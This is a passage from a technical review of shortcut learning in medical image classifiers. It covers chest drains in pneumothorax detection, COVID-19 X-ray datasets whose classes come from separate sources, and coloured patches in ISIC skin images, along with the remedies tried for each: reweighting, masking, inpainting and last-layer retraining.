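| Pneumothorax with drain | Pneumothorax without drain | Neither | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH-CXR14 |
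|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| 150 | 150 | 300 | 81.0 | 74.4 |
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 76.7 | 65.5 |

More training data from the same source only slightly narrowed the gap between cases with and without drains. When the training set grew from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the gap fell from 10.4 to 8.0 points on CheXpert and from 17.1 to 15.6 points on NIH-CXR14.

None of the three test sets includes patients with a drain but no pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so a network that treated every drain as proof of a pneumothorax would lose no accuracy on them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) includes this group. In its CheXpert training set of 2,307 images, 75 percent of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and 75 percent of patients without a pneumothorax had no drain. A network trained with ERM had an AUC of 0.995 on test images that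 fit this pattern and 0.226 on those that broke it. On the images that broke it, the network usually gave a higher score to a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax than to one with a pneumothorax and no drain.

In about 577 training images, a quarter of the total, there was a drain without a pneumothorax or a pneumothorax without a drain, so this failure doesn't require a near-empty group. In these data, a drain triples the odds of a pneumothorax, and its absence cuts them to a third. A network that uses the drain this way needs evidence from the lungs strong enough to outweigh a nine-to-one ratio if it is to rank an image with a pneumothorax but no drain above one with a drain but no pneumothorax.

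The exact value of 0.226 is somewhat uncertain because the test set has only 25 images per group, which implies a standard error of about 0.07. The drains were also probably unusually easy to see, because their labels came from a classifier and Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions. On SIIM-ACR, another pneumothorax collection, with 8,460 training images, the AUC on pattern-breaking images was 0.496.

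Other models depend less on drains. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), the AUC of several existing models dropped by 5.3 to 8.8 percent on images without drains, while the paper's own model did about equally well with and without them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) tested classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text. Their AUC on NIH-CXR14 was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Some subgroups in that study had too few positive cases to calculate a confidence interval.

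Drains can also create an apparent difference between groups of patients. In the CheXpert experiments of *Slicing Through Bias*, pneumothorax detection differed significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant after the team balanced the data by drain.

Another option is to leave out every image with a drain, as *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* did. Its systems had AUCs above 0.94. Excluding these images prevents a network from learning the shortcut, but it empties both drain groups, so the results don't show how the systems would handle a patient with a drain.

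### What a count of zero shows

An empty group in a sample doesn't prove that such cases never occur. In the ISIC download by Nauta and colleagues, none of the 2,506 malignant images had a patch. Suppose each malignant image independently had a probability p of containing one. The chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{2506}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/2506}\approx\frac{3}{2506}\approx 0.12\%.$$

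If more than 0.12 percent of malignant images had a patch, a count of zero would happen less than one time in 20, so 0.12 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. For any large sample with a count of zero, dividing three by the sample size approximates this bound. Even at the upper bound, finding five malignant images with a patch would take about 4,200 more malignant images on average.

The bound applies only to images gathered in the same way. ISIC's malignant images came from clinics and studies that, as far as anyone can tell, didn't use colored patches. If a clinic puts a patch beside every lesion, it will have one beside every cancer, and the bound from the 2,506 images won't apply there. Similarly, none of the 8,973 patched images showed a cancer, which gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent for malignancy among patched lesions. Those lesions were moles on the backs of schoolchildren,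 so this bound may not hold for other patients or other kinds of lesions.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but patch use tends to vary by study rather than by image. If the malignant images came from ten studies, and each study used patches on all its lesions or on none, the effective sample size would be ten. The upper bound on the share of such studies that use patches would then be 26 percent.

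## Chest X-ray collections where each class came from a different source

In the ISIC archive, one of the four groups is empty. Many early collections for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had two empty groups, because their makers took the positive images from one source and the negative images from another. The source is the artifact here, as the patch is in ISIC, and it includes every difference between the two repositories, such as scanners, cropping, contrast and lettering.

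### When source and diagnosis coincide

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset of this kind to reproduce common practice. These are the sizes of the two repositories before the team selected images by type of view:

| | NIH ChestX-ray14 | GitHub-COVID |
|---|---|---|
| No COVID-19 | 112,120 | 0 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 408 |

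Let Y be 1 for a COVID-19 image and A be 1 for an image from GitHub-COVID. Every image then has A = Y, and for any positive weights w,

$$P_w(Y=1\mid A=1)=1,\qquad P_w(Y=1\mid A=0)=0.$$

In these collections, the correlation between source and diagnosis is exactly 1, compared with about −0.30 for patches and malignancy in ISIC. No weighting can lower it. Inverse-frequency weights would only balance the classes, and the only two non-empty groups for Group DRO are the classes themselves. The test that Reimers and colleagues used on the patches also fails, because it requires the artifact to vary among images with the same diagnosis. Separating the two variables requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that a letter in the corner of an X-ray is not a symptom.

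DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. They point out that it also rules out unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular family of methods that train a network to produce internal features Z that carry no information about the source. When source and diagnosis coincide, such features carry no information about the disease either:

$$Z\perp A\ \text{ and }\ A=Y\;\Rightarrow\;Z\perp Y.$$

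This tie is incomplete in ISIC because many benign images have no patch. In the training split of Le and colleagues, 19.7 percent of the 9,714 lesions without a patch are malignant. A classifier that used only patches couldn't tell these lesions apart, and its average loss couldn't fall below 0.29. To do better, a network has to learn how benign and malignant skin differ. In the X-ray dataset, a classifier that recognizes only the source can bring the training loss to zero without using the lungs.

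In the example with points in a plane from Mahajan and colleagues, suppose the horizontal coordinate is the appearance of the lungs, the vertical one is the source, and only two groups have images: healthy lungs from one source and diseased lungs from the other. For diseased lungs from the "healthy" source, the best possible classifier gives a disease probability of 0.5 when the source is hard to recognize and 0.0000001 when it is easy. With all four groups, the probability would be 0.88. Group DRO's exact solution reached 0.88 with three groups, but with two it is the same as the solution for equal weights. Mahajan and colleagues' method for inferring a missing group can't help here because it needs three of the four groups.

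### How the COVID-19 collections were assembled

Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public in early 2020. Most developers used GitHub-COVID, a repository of images from scientific publications and websites, and added COVID-negative images from older collections. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes several such datasets. One team combined 50 COVID-19 images from the repository with 50 images of healthy people from a pneumonia collection on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and reported an accuracy of 98 percent. The Kaggle collection contains only X-rays of children, so a network could have scored well by telling children from adults.

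Another team took its COVID-19, pneumonia and healthy images from three different datasets. The healthy images in the original dataset for COVID-Net, one of the best-known COVID-19 networks, also showed children, so other researchers added new images. Replacing children with adults removes one difference between the classes, but if the new images also come from a separate source, the same two groups remain empty.

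### Internal and external tests

DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, separately on the dataset in the table above and on a second one. The second dataset combined 96,270 negative images from PadChest, collected at a hospital in Valencia, with 1,596 positive images from BIMCV-COVID-19+, collected at several hospitals in the same region. They tested each network on held-out images from the dataset it was trained on and on images from the other dataset.

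The networks trained on the first dataset did very well on the internal test but lost half of their predictive performance on the external one. "Half" probably refers to the AUC's margin above the 0.5 of random guessing, which would be halved by a drop from 0.98 to 0.74, for example. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well internally and poorly externally, although the team had expected fewer problems because its images came from one region. Each class in that dataset still came from its own repository, and the images came from different periods and partly different hospitals.

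The gap remained with simpler models. It also remained when a BIMCV image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which was meant to test whether the external cases were just milder.

To find out what the networks used, the team made saliency maps, which mark the regions that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also image edges, the diaphragm, arrows and laterality markers (letters that show which side of the body is which). They then edited individual images and compared the effect of each edit with that of 1,000 random patches of the same size.

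| Edit | Change in the log-odds of COVID-19 | Change in the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from a positive image placed on a negative one | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1,000,000 | 4 |
| Marker from a negative image placed on a positive one | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 |
| Shoulders moved to the upper corners of a negative image | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 |

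The last column follows from the reported p-values. The edits show that a marker alone can reverse a prediction, though the average effect over many images may be smaller. Shoulder position matters because the shoulders tended to appear higher in the positive images.

Even the external score may be too high. In both datasets, the positive and negative images come from different repositories, so a shortcut present in both datasets, such as patient positioning, also raises the external score. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from recognizing the disease.

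### Hiding the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could recognize the source of an image without seeing the lungs. They resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, covered the center with a black square of up to 300 by 300 pixels, and trained AlexNet, an older image network, to tell four datasets apart. With the largest square, the AUCs for pairs of datasets ranged from 0.928 to 0.999. Parts of the lungs remained visible in some images, but these fragments can hardly explain scores this high.

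In a second experiment, the network had to distinguish COVID-19 images from all others, and the test negatives came from a dataset it had not seen. The AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 for two collections made up mainly of adults. For the Kaggle images of children, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how the team divided the COVID-19 images. An AUC below 0.5 means the network usually rated these children, who were healthy or had another kind of pneumonia, as more likely to have COVID-19 than actual COVID-19 patients. The network had learned what two sources of negatives looked like, and the children's images resembled neither.

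Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, used a segmentation network to trace the lungs and removed them step by step. If a classifier depended on the lungs, its AUC should have fallen toward 0.5. When the team combined 4,878 negative images from CheXpert with 424 COVID-19 images from GitHub-COVID, removing the lungs made little difference. Because the outline of the removed area could reveal information about the disease, the researchers repeated the test with plain rectangles on one of their pneumonia datasets, and the results did not change significantly.

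Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, did the reverse and blacked out everything except the lungs. They used a version of COVIDx, the dataset made for COVID-Net, in which all negatives came from one pneumonia collection and the positives came from five other repositories. On internal test images, four networks had a sensitivity of 77 to 87 percent with the whole image and 80 to 87 percent with only the lungs. On images from BIMCV, their sensitivity with only the lungs was 43 to 71 percent. The team attributes the bias that remained after masking to differences between sources in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, which persisted even after it standardized the brightness of all images.

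Some of the high internal score could be real, since X-rays chosen for publication probably show more pronounced disease.

### Reversing the sources

Dhont and colleagues also ran a test in which severity can't explain the result. BIMCV has both positive and negative images, so they could take either class from it and the other from COVIDx. They trained four networks on one combination and tested them on the opposite one, with 300 images per class. The table gives the percentage of BIMCV images that the networks misclassified after the switch. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the reported precision and sensitivity.

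| Network | BIMCV negative in training, positive in the test | BIMCV positive in training, negative in the test |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 95 | 98 |
| ResNet50 | 92 | 95 |
| InceptionV3 | 96 | 98 |
| DenseNet201 | 96 | 100 |

The networks gave nearly every BIMCV image the label that BIMCV images had in training, whether or not the patient had COVID-19. On test images with the same combination of sources as in training, the networks had a sensitivity of 84 to 100 percent.

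The COVIDx images followed the pattern less closely. Networks trained with COVIDx negatives still recognized 42 to 80 percent of the COVIDx positives after the switch. This is probably because the positives and negatives in COVIDx come from different repositories, so the positives in that test came from sources the networks had never seen.

### The same pattern in newer audits

Recent audits have found strong links between source and diagnosis in other medical datasets. In a collection of brain MRI scans, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) traced 1,229 of the 1,416 training images without a tumor to a single source, Br35H. The tumor images came mainly from another source or had no identifiable source. Br35H also supplied 391 of the 400 test images without a tumor, so a network that recognizes this source would score well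 on the test set too. Because some images have no known source, the audit can't establish whether any group is completely empty.

A second dataset may not provide an independent check. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a popular brain tumor collection assembled from three sources, including Br35H and an older collection called SARTAJ. Researchers have used SARTAJ and the combined collection as if they were separate datasets.

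In mammography, *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) proposes checking, before any training, for links between the label and technical properties such as image dimensions. Both copies of the KAU-BCMD dataset failed this check, as did the pooled images of the CMMD dataset. For chest X-rays, a network in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified almost perfectly which of four public datasets an image came from. Recognizing the source does no harm by itself, but if each class comes from a different one of these datasets, the network can easily use the source to predict the class.

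### Both classes from one source

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each institution in a study collect both positive and negative images.

Dadrast and Usefi (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, compared the two designs. They first trained two networks on tumor slices from the Duke dataset and tumor-free slices from fastMRI. They then added tumor slices from fastMRI and tumor-free slices from Duke. They tested the networks on images from a third dataset, MAMA-MIA. The results are in percent, and the specificities are derived from the other reported figures.

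| Training data | Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source per class | WaveViT-Small | 50.5 | 99.9 | 1 |
| One source per class | EfficientNet-B3 | 52.7 | 99.5 | 6 |
| Both sources in each class | WaveViT-Small | 84.6 | 96.5 | 73 |
| Both sources in each class | EfficientNet-B3 | 88.8 | 99.7 | 78 |

With one source per class, the networks classified almost every slice as containing a tumor. Training on the mixed set fixed most of this, even though 84 percent of its tumor slices came from Duke and 71 percent of its other slices came from fastMRI. But even the smallest group in the mixed set had 2,416 slices.

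Part of the gain may instead have come from the mixed training set matching the test more closely, since the added tumor-free slices from Duke came from women with breast cancer, as did the tumor-free slices in the test. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

For COVID-19, Dhont and colleagues trained on BIMCV alone, with positives and negatives from the same 11 medical centers. Sensitivity was only 59 to 71 percent on BIMCV, but it was similar on COVIDx, at 57 to 72 percent. The figures are low partly because BIMCV probably includes mild cases with no visible signs on an X-ray. Maguolo and Nanni describe another study in which a team collected its own positive and negative images and reached an AUC of 0.80, well below the near-perfect results on merged datasets.

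A single source can still contain shortcuts. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues also removed the lungs from the images in three pneumonia datasets, each with both sick and healthy patients. The AUC was still about 0.88 on PadChest, 0.79 on a collection from the Radiological Society of North America and 0.74 on CheXpert. Hospitals may use different machines for patients they suspect of having pneumonia, and very ill patients may be positioned differently. Researchers who know which machine took each image can count the images in each group within a hospital and look for empty groups.

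## Taking the artifact out of the training images

Developers who can't collect new photographs can edit the ones they have. Removing the colored patches from the ISIC training images leaves only two groups, benign and malignant lesions without a patch. Both groups have plenty of images, and patches no longer help to predict the label.

Berseth (2017), in *ISIC 2017*, cropped two kinds of artifact out of the training images by hand for an entry to that year's challenge. All the training images with "colored gauze" showed moles, and all those with a bright light on both side edges showed seborrheic keratoses, a harmless kind of growth. The same bright lights seemed to appear in the test images, so Berseth also listed 16 of those images and predicted that all of them would show seborrheic keratoses.

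That challenge had only 2,000 training images. The full archive has almost 9,000 images with a patch, so later teams used automatic methods to delete those images, hide everything around the lesion, or paint over the patches.

### Discarding the patched images

Rieger and colleagues trained one network on all their ISIC training images and another on only those without a patch. They used VGG16 for both, trained only the final layers, and weighted the two classes equally. The table shows averages over three runs. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision.

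| Training images | AUC, test images without patches | F1, test images without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Only those without a patch | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The standard deviations were below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1, so the gain in F1 is probably real, while the gain in AUC could be noise. Deleting almost half of the benign images therefore did not lower either score on these tests. The network could probably have learned little from the deleted images, because most of them show lesions that are easy to tell from cancer.

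Deleting the images with patches mainly reduces the variety of the training set. By the counts given earlier, only about 280 of the 9,251 images of children's moles would remain, so the network would learn almost entirely from adults. But deletion also removes the other features that set the SONIC study apart, such as its camera, its scale and the children's skin, whereas painting over the patches leaves them in place.

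Neither test set includes a cancer with a patch, so the scores can't show whether the second network ignores patches.

Discarding images works less well in other datasets. In the COVID-19 collections where each class has its own source, deleting one source removes a whole class. In the NIH chest X-rays, discarding every image with a drain would remove most of the test cases of collapsed lung.

### Cropping and masking

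If the artifact lies beside the lesion, a developer can keep every image and hide the area around the lesion. A segmentation network labels each pixel as lesion or skin, which gives an outline of the lesion. The developer then blacks out everything outside the outline or crops the image to a rectangle around it.

Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2021), in *Crop it, but not too much*, measured how much this reduces performance on 7,818 images of moles and melanomas from the 2018 ISIC challenge. They trained VGG16 networks on nine versions of the images, using ten training/test splits for each. The table shows the mean results for six of these versions, in percent.

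| Version of the images | Accuracy | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.2 | 92.6 | 75.2 |
| Outer 30 percent hidden | 89.8 | 92.0 | 76.8 |
| Everything outside the lesion blacked out | 88.5 | 90.5 | 76.2 |
| Cropped to the lesion, skin in the corners visible | 92.6 | 94.7 | 80.1 |
| Cropped to the lesion, skin blacked out | 83.3 | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| Cropped to a 10 percent larger outline, the rest blacked out | 88.4 | 91.1 | 72.9 |

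Cropping alone improved accuracy by 2.4 points, probably because the lesion then filled more of the network's small input. Cropping and blacking out the skin lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, and the loss came from moles that the network now classified as melanomas.

Missing skin can't fully explain that drop. Blacking out the surroundings without cropping leaves the same lesion pixels visible, yet the loss was only 1.7 points. Nunnari and colleagues suggest that a network needs some healthy skin to "justify" calling a lesion a mole, because maps of the image regions that most influenced its predictions often highlighted the skin around moles. They also mention imprecise outlines as a possible cause. *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, an earlier version of the study, found that hiding the outer border caused a significant loss of 2.7 points, which the later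 version didn't find. Differences of two or three points may therefore depend on details of the training.

Other dermoscopy studies have also found that removing all the skin is harmful. Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation*, found that it significantly reduced overall performance on the 2017 challenge images. Enlarging the outline by a factor of 1.4 and then cropping, which left a margin around the lesion, didn't harm melanoma detection. They cite earlier evidence that a lesion's color relative to the surrounding skin is useful for diagnosis.

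Bissoto and colleagues replaced the lesion's surroundings with the average of all training images instead of black. The AUC fell from 86.3 to 81.5 percent on ISIC images and from 83.5 to 77.1 percent on a teaching atlas. If the surroundings had contained only shortcuts specific to ISIC, removing them shouldn't have lowered the AUC on the atlas. But some of the loss on the atlas may be due to its lesion outlines, which came from a segmentation network instead of experts.

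Masking did help in part of a 2021 study by Maron, Hekler and colleagues, *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*. They trained networks on two collections and tested them on held-out images from the same collection and on images from elsewhere. The table gives balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) in percent.

| Training collection | Test images | Whole image | Lesion only |
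|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Same collection | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| HAM10000 | Elsewhere | 57.6 | 69.9 |
| ISIC 2017 | Same collection | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| ISIC 2017 | Elsewhere | 77.6 | 78.2 |

The 12-point gain came mostly from PH2, a Portuguese collection in which most images have black corners. The networks trained on whole HAM10000 images seem to have treated black corners as a sign of melanoma. Cropping the corners off the PH2 images raised these networks' specificity from 30.9 to 65.8 percent. On images from two German hospitals, masking lowered balanced accuracy by about 5 points for both training collections.

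The outline can also become an artifact. Maron and colleagues normally used outlines drawn by their segmentation network. When they switched to a dermatologist's outlines for PH2, the specificity of the classifiers trained on ISIC fell from 82.4 to 63.2 percent, although the lesions were the same. These classifiers had apparently adapted to how the network draws borders.

A mask that keeps only the lungs in a chest X-ray can remove signs of disease, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained networks on X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs and still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. That score could reflect real signs of disease, shortcuts or both, and a lungs-only mask would remove all of them. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found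 that tight lung masks consistently reduced performance and looser ones reduced it less. But doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, so a mask that keeps the disc loses little. Sourget and colleagues got a higher AUC for glaucoma from the disc alone than from the whole photograph of the eye, 0.78 against 0.68.

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) varies the background instead of removing it, replacing the skin around each lesion with textured synthetic skin in one of several tones, for both melanomas and other lesions. This kept accuracy on HAM10000 about the same and cut errors caused by a change of background to almost a quarter. Untextured backgrounds eliminated the benefit. Random backgrounds also helped, so realistic skin tones aren't essential. The method finds the lesion without human outlines, but not very precisely. On average, the overlap between its mask and a dermatologist's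 outline was 42 percent of the area covered by either. Some masks therefore probably cut into the lesion or leave a strip of the original skin.

None of these studies tested cancers with colored patches. A crop may not remove the whole patch, because the SONIC team stuck the patches right below the moles and a rectangle around a round lesion includes some skin.

### Painting over the patches

Inpainting changes only the area of the patch. Nauta and colleagues had used it to test their original classifier, and they used the same masks and inpainting network to fill in the patches in the training images, about 7,200 in all. They had widened each mask by about four pixels on every side, using a 9-by-9-pixel ellipse, and had trained the inpainting network for 25 passes on unpatched skin only. They then trained a new VGG16 classifier on the repaired images with the same settings as before.

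The masks are the hardest part to reproduce for other artifacts. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) provides masks for the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC challenge, covering 9,187 cases of dark borders, 3,445 of ruler marks and 621 of ink. Annotators drew the ink and border masks by hand, and several reviewers checked them. The set has no masks for colored patches and combines hair and ruler marks in the same masks, so removing only the rulers would first require separating the two.

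On the full test set, the retrained classifier had a sensitivity of 86.8 percent and a specificity of 77.5 percent, compared with 90.2 and 75.0 percent for the original. The table shows how the retrained classifier responded to edited test images. The pasting test again uses 361 malignant images.

| Edit to the test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Patches removed from benign images | 99.9% | 99.3% |
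| Patches pasted beside malignant lesions | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Random areas filled in, malignant images | 86.8% | 79.3% |
| Random areas filled in, benign images without a patch | 58.6% | 63.2% |

Removing the patches had lowered the original classifier's specificity to 78.8 percent. The retrained classifier's specificity stayed at 99.3 percent, so it no longer relies on a patch to classify these lesions as benign. But this test is easy, because the retrained classifier had trained on thousands of benign SONIC images edited in the same way. It correctly classified only 58.6 percent of the other benign lesions. This 41-point gap fits the earlier evidence that SONIC lesions are easier to classify for reasons besides the patch.

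The retrained classifier did less well on the pasting test. Adding a patch made it miss about 39 percent of the cancers it had recognized without one, compared with 78 percent for the original classifier. This is an improvement, but a classifier that ignored patches would miss almost none of them.

### Why pasted patches still change the answer

The control described earlier, in which Nauta and colleagues filled the covered area with generated skin, rules out hidden skin as the cause.

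The repair may instead have created a new artifact. All the images with a filled area in the new training set are benign, so the group "malignant with filled area" is empty, just as "malignant with patch" was before. A network could learn that traces of inpainting mean "benign". There is some evidence of this, because random fills lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity by 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 points for the original classifier, which had never trained on a filled image. Nauta and colleagues see little sign of such a shortcut. The difference could also arise if more of the retrained classifier's scores lie close to the threshold, where a small change can reverse the answer.

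Either way, a link between filled areas and benign lesions can't explain the pasting result, because the pasted images contain no generated skin and filling the same area had little effect. To keep a model from learning that link, developers can fill random areas in malignant training images too, so that a filled area no longer predicts the label. Nauta and colleagues suggest adding randomly inpainted images if the shortcut does appear.

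Some patches may also have survived the repair because the color-based masks are imperfect, but nobody has counted how many. Any that remain would all be in benign images. Even a few might matter, since in the earlier example with points in a plane, a weight of only 0.001 on the patched benign group was enough to make the classifier label a patched cancer benign.

Nauta and colleagues favor a fourth explanation, that the patch is unfamiliar to the retrained classifier and makes its output unreliable. A simplified classifier with one trainable layer shows how this can happen. Let φ(x) be the list of features that the frozen layers compute from an image, and let the malignancy score be w·φ(x) + b, where w holds one weight per feature. If pasting a patch changes the features by δ, the score changes by w·δ, so the patch has no effect on the score only if w·δ is zero.

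Training moves the weights from their starting values $w_0$ in small steps of size η. At step t, the classifier gives image $x_t$ a malignancy probability $p_t$, and the label $y_t$ is 1 for malignant and 0 for benign. With the usual logarithmic loss, the effect of a patch after training is

$$w\cdot\delta=w_0\cdot\delta+\eta\sum_t (y_t-p_t)\,\varphi(x_t)\cdot\delta.$$

The first term is left over from the starting weights. The second depends on how much the features of a patch overlap with those of ordinary training images. A saturated disc may activate features for smooth surfaces or bright colors. These features also occur in lesions and skin, so training gives them weights even without the patches. If the sum of the two terms isn't zero, no training step corrects it, because the training set has no patched images.

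For example, suppose smooth areas are more common in benign images, so training gives this feature a weight of −1.5. If a patch raises the feature by 1, the log-odds of malignancy fall by 1.5. A cancer's predicted probability of malignancy would then fall from 0.60 to 0.25, below the threshold of 0.4, although the classifier has learned nothing about patches.

Removing the patches from the training images therefore means that training no longer favors using them, but it doesn't teach the network to ignore them. The hypothetical classifiers A and B still fit the training set equally well, because they differ only on patched lesions. Discarding the patched images before training has the same effect.

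In the pasting test, the malignancy probability fell for 93.4 percent of the cancers. A drop this consistent could come from a learned association or from the patches being unfamiliar, since similar patches change the features in similar ways. The team didn't run a control with gray discs, which would help to separate the two explanations. If sensitivity fell just as much with the discs, leftover patches would be an unlikely cause.

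A clinic could also remove patches from new photographs before classifying them. The retrained classifier would then receive images of cancers with a filled area instead of a patch, so its 79.3 percent sensitivity on randomly filled images is a better estimate of how it would perform than its 51.2 percent sensitivity on images with a patch. However, the software would have to find every patch, and if a patch covers part of the lesion, inpainting would replace the hidden part with healthy-looking skin.

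## Adding the missing group by collection, pasting or generation

Reweighting and Group DRO need images in every group, so the direct remedy for an empty group is to add images to it. Real photographs are the best evidence but the hardest to get. The alternatives are to paste an artifact onto existing photographs or to use an image generator.

### Photographing cancers with a patch

A clinic could collect photographs of malignant lesions with patches by placing a patch beside every suspicious lesion before diagnosis. In MSK-2, the ISIC collection of biopsied lesions, about one image in ten shows a melanoma. At that rate, the clinic would have to patch about 1,000 lesions to photograph 100 melanomas with patches.

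The archive should then take the other 900 lesions. If it added only the melanomas, every patch in the new clinic's photographs would appear with cancer and every patch in SONIC's with a harmless mole. A network could learn both rules by telling the two cameras apart. The clinic could also photograph each lesion with and without the patch to test for the shortcut without editing any images.

None of the teams that studied the patches had photographs of cancers with patches, so they either pasted patches onto images of cancers or worked without that group. In breast MRI, Dadrast and Usefi filled two empty groups with real slices, and accuracy improved greatly.

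Rulers occur beside both benign and malignant lesions, so researchers can empty some groups on purpose and compare a repair with real images. Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) did this in *MaskMedPaint* with data from the ISIC 2018 challenge. Their training set had 228 malignant lesions with a ruler, 811 benign lesions without one, and no images in the other two groups. A network trained on it correctly classified 93.0 percent of test images that followed this pattern, but only 14.6 percent of those that broke it.

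For comparison, the team trained a network on 1,871 real images, of which 1,031 broke the pattern. It correctly classified 62.8 percent of the test images that followed the pattern and 74.2 percent of those that broke it. Each of the four test groups had 70 images, so the overall average is the midpoint of these two figures, 68.5 percent, up from 53.8 percent. Some of the gain may come from training on more images.

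### Retraining only the last layer

A large network can easily memorize a small group, whether its images are real or edited. Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, reduces this risk by using the small group only to fit the network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

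1. Train a network on all the training images with ERM. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer. For an image x, the remaining layers return a list of numbers z, the image's features.
3. Assemble a small set with the same number of images from each group. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these images, leaving the other layers unchanged.
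5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

With two classes, fitting the new layer is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\bigl(\sigma(w\cdot z_i+b),\,y_i\bigr)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

Here m is the number of images in the balanced set, and σ turns a score into a probability. The last term penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This penalty is important because the balanced set often has fewer images than each image has features. Its strength, λ, is the only setting to tune.

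On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent and lowered average accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 percent. Both experiments used balanced images from the validation set.

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute these gains to what the network has already learned. They trained a network with ERM on a version of Waterbirds with no birds on the "wrong" background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent when the same birds appeared on plain gray. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7 percent on the gray images. The first network could therefore recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

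Retraining the last layer has limits. In a harder test, each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label in every training image, a new last layer could no longer reliably tell cars from trucks. ISIC is less extreme, because a network has to learn something about lesions to classify images without a patch.

Useful features can also get lost before they reach the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted the new classifier to features from all layers, and worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several benchmarks.

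### Sixty cancers with pasted patches

DFR needs a balanced set, which the ISIC archive can't provide because it lacks malignant lesions with a patch. In 2023, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and added 60 images from each of the other three groups. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet50 on these 240 images. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

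| | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant without patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant with pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Accuracy on both malignant groups rose sharply, but accuracy on unpatched benign lesions fell by almost 17 points. Much of this looks like a shift in the threshold. Half of the images in the retraining set were malignant, compared with 12 percent in the original training set, which would have pushed the new layer toward classifying more lesions as malignant. For lesions without a patch, the mean of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3 to 81.8 percent, so the network had become only slightly better at telling them apart.

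Retraining seems to have made the network more likely to call a lesion malignant when a patch is pasted into the image. Before retraining, a pasted patch barely changed accuracy on malignant lesions. Afterwards, accuracy was 12.8 points higher with a patch than without one. A threshold can't explain this gap, because a network that ignored patches would be equally accurate with and without them, whatever its threshold.

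Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded mainly to patches, skin or image edges, and DFR gave these a weight of zero. Others responded to the lesion even when there was a patch. A third, mixed kind responded to the lesion in unpatched images but to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of these mixed features.

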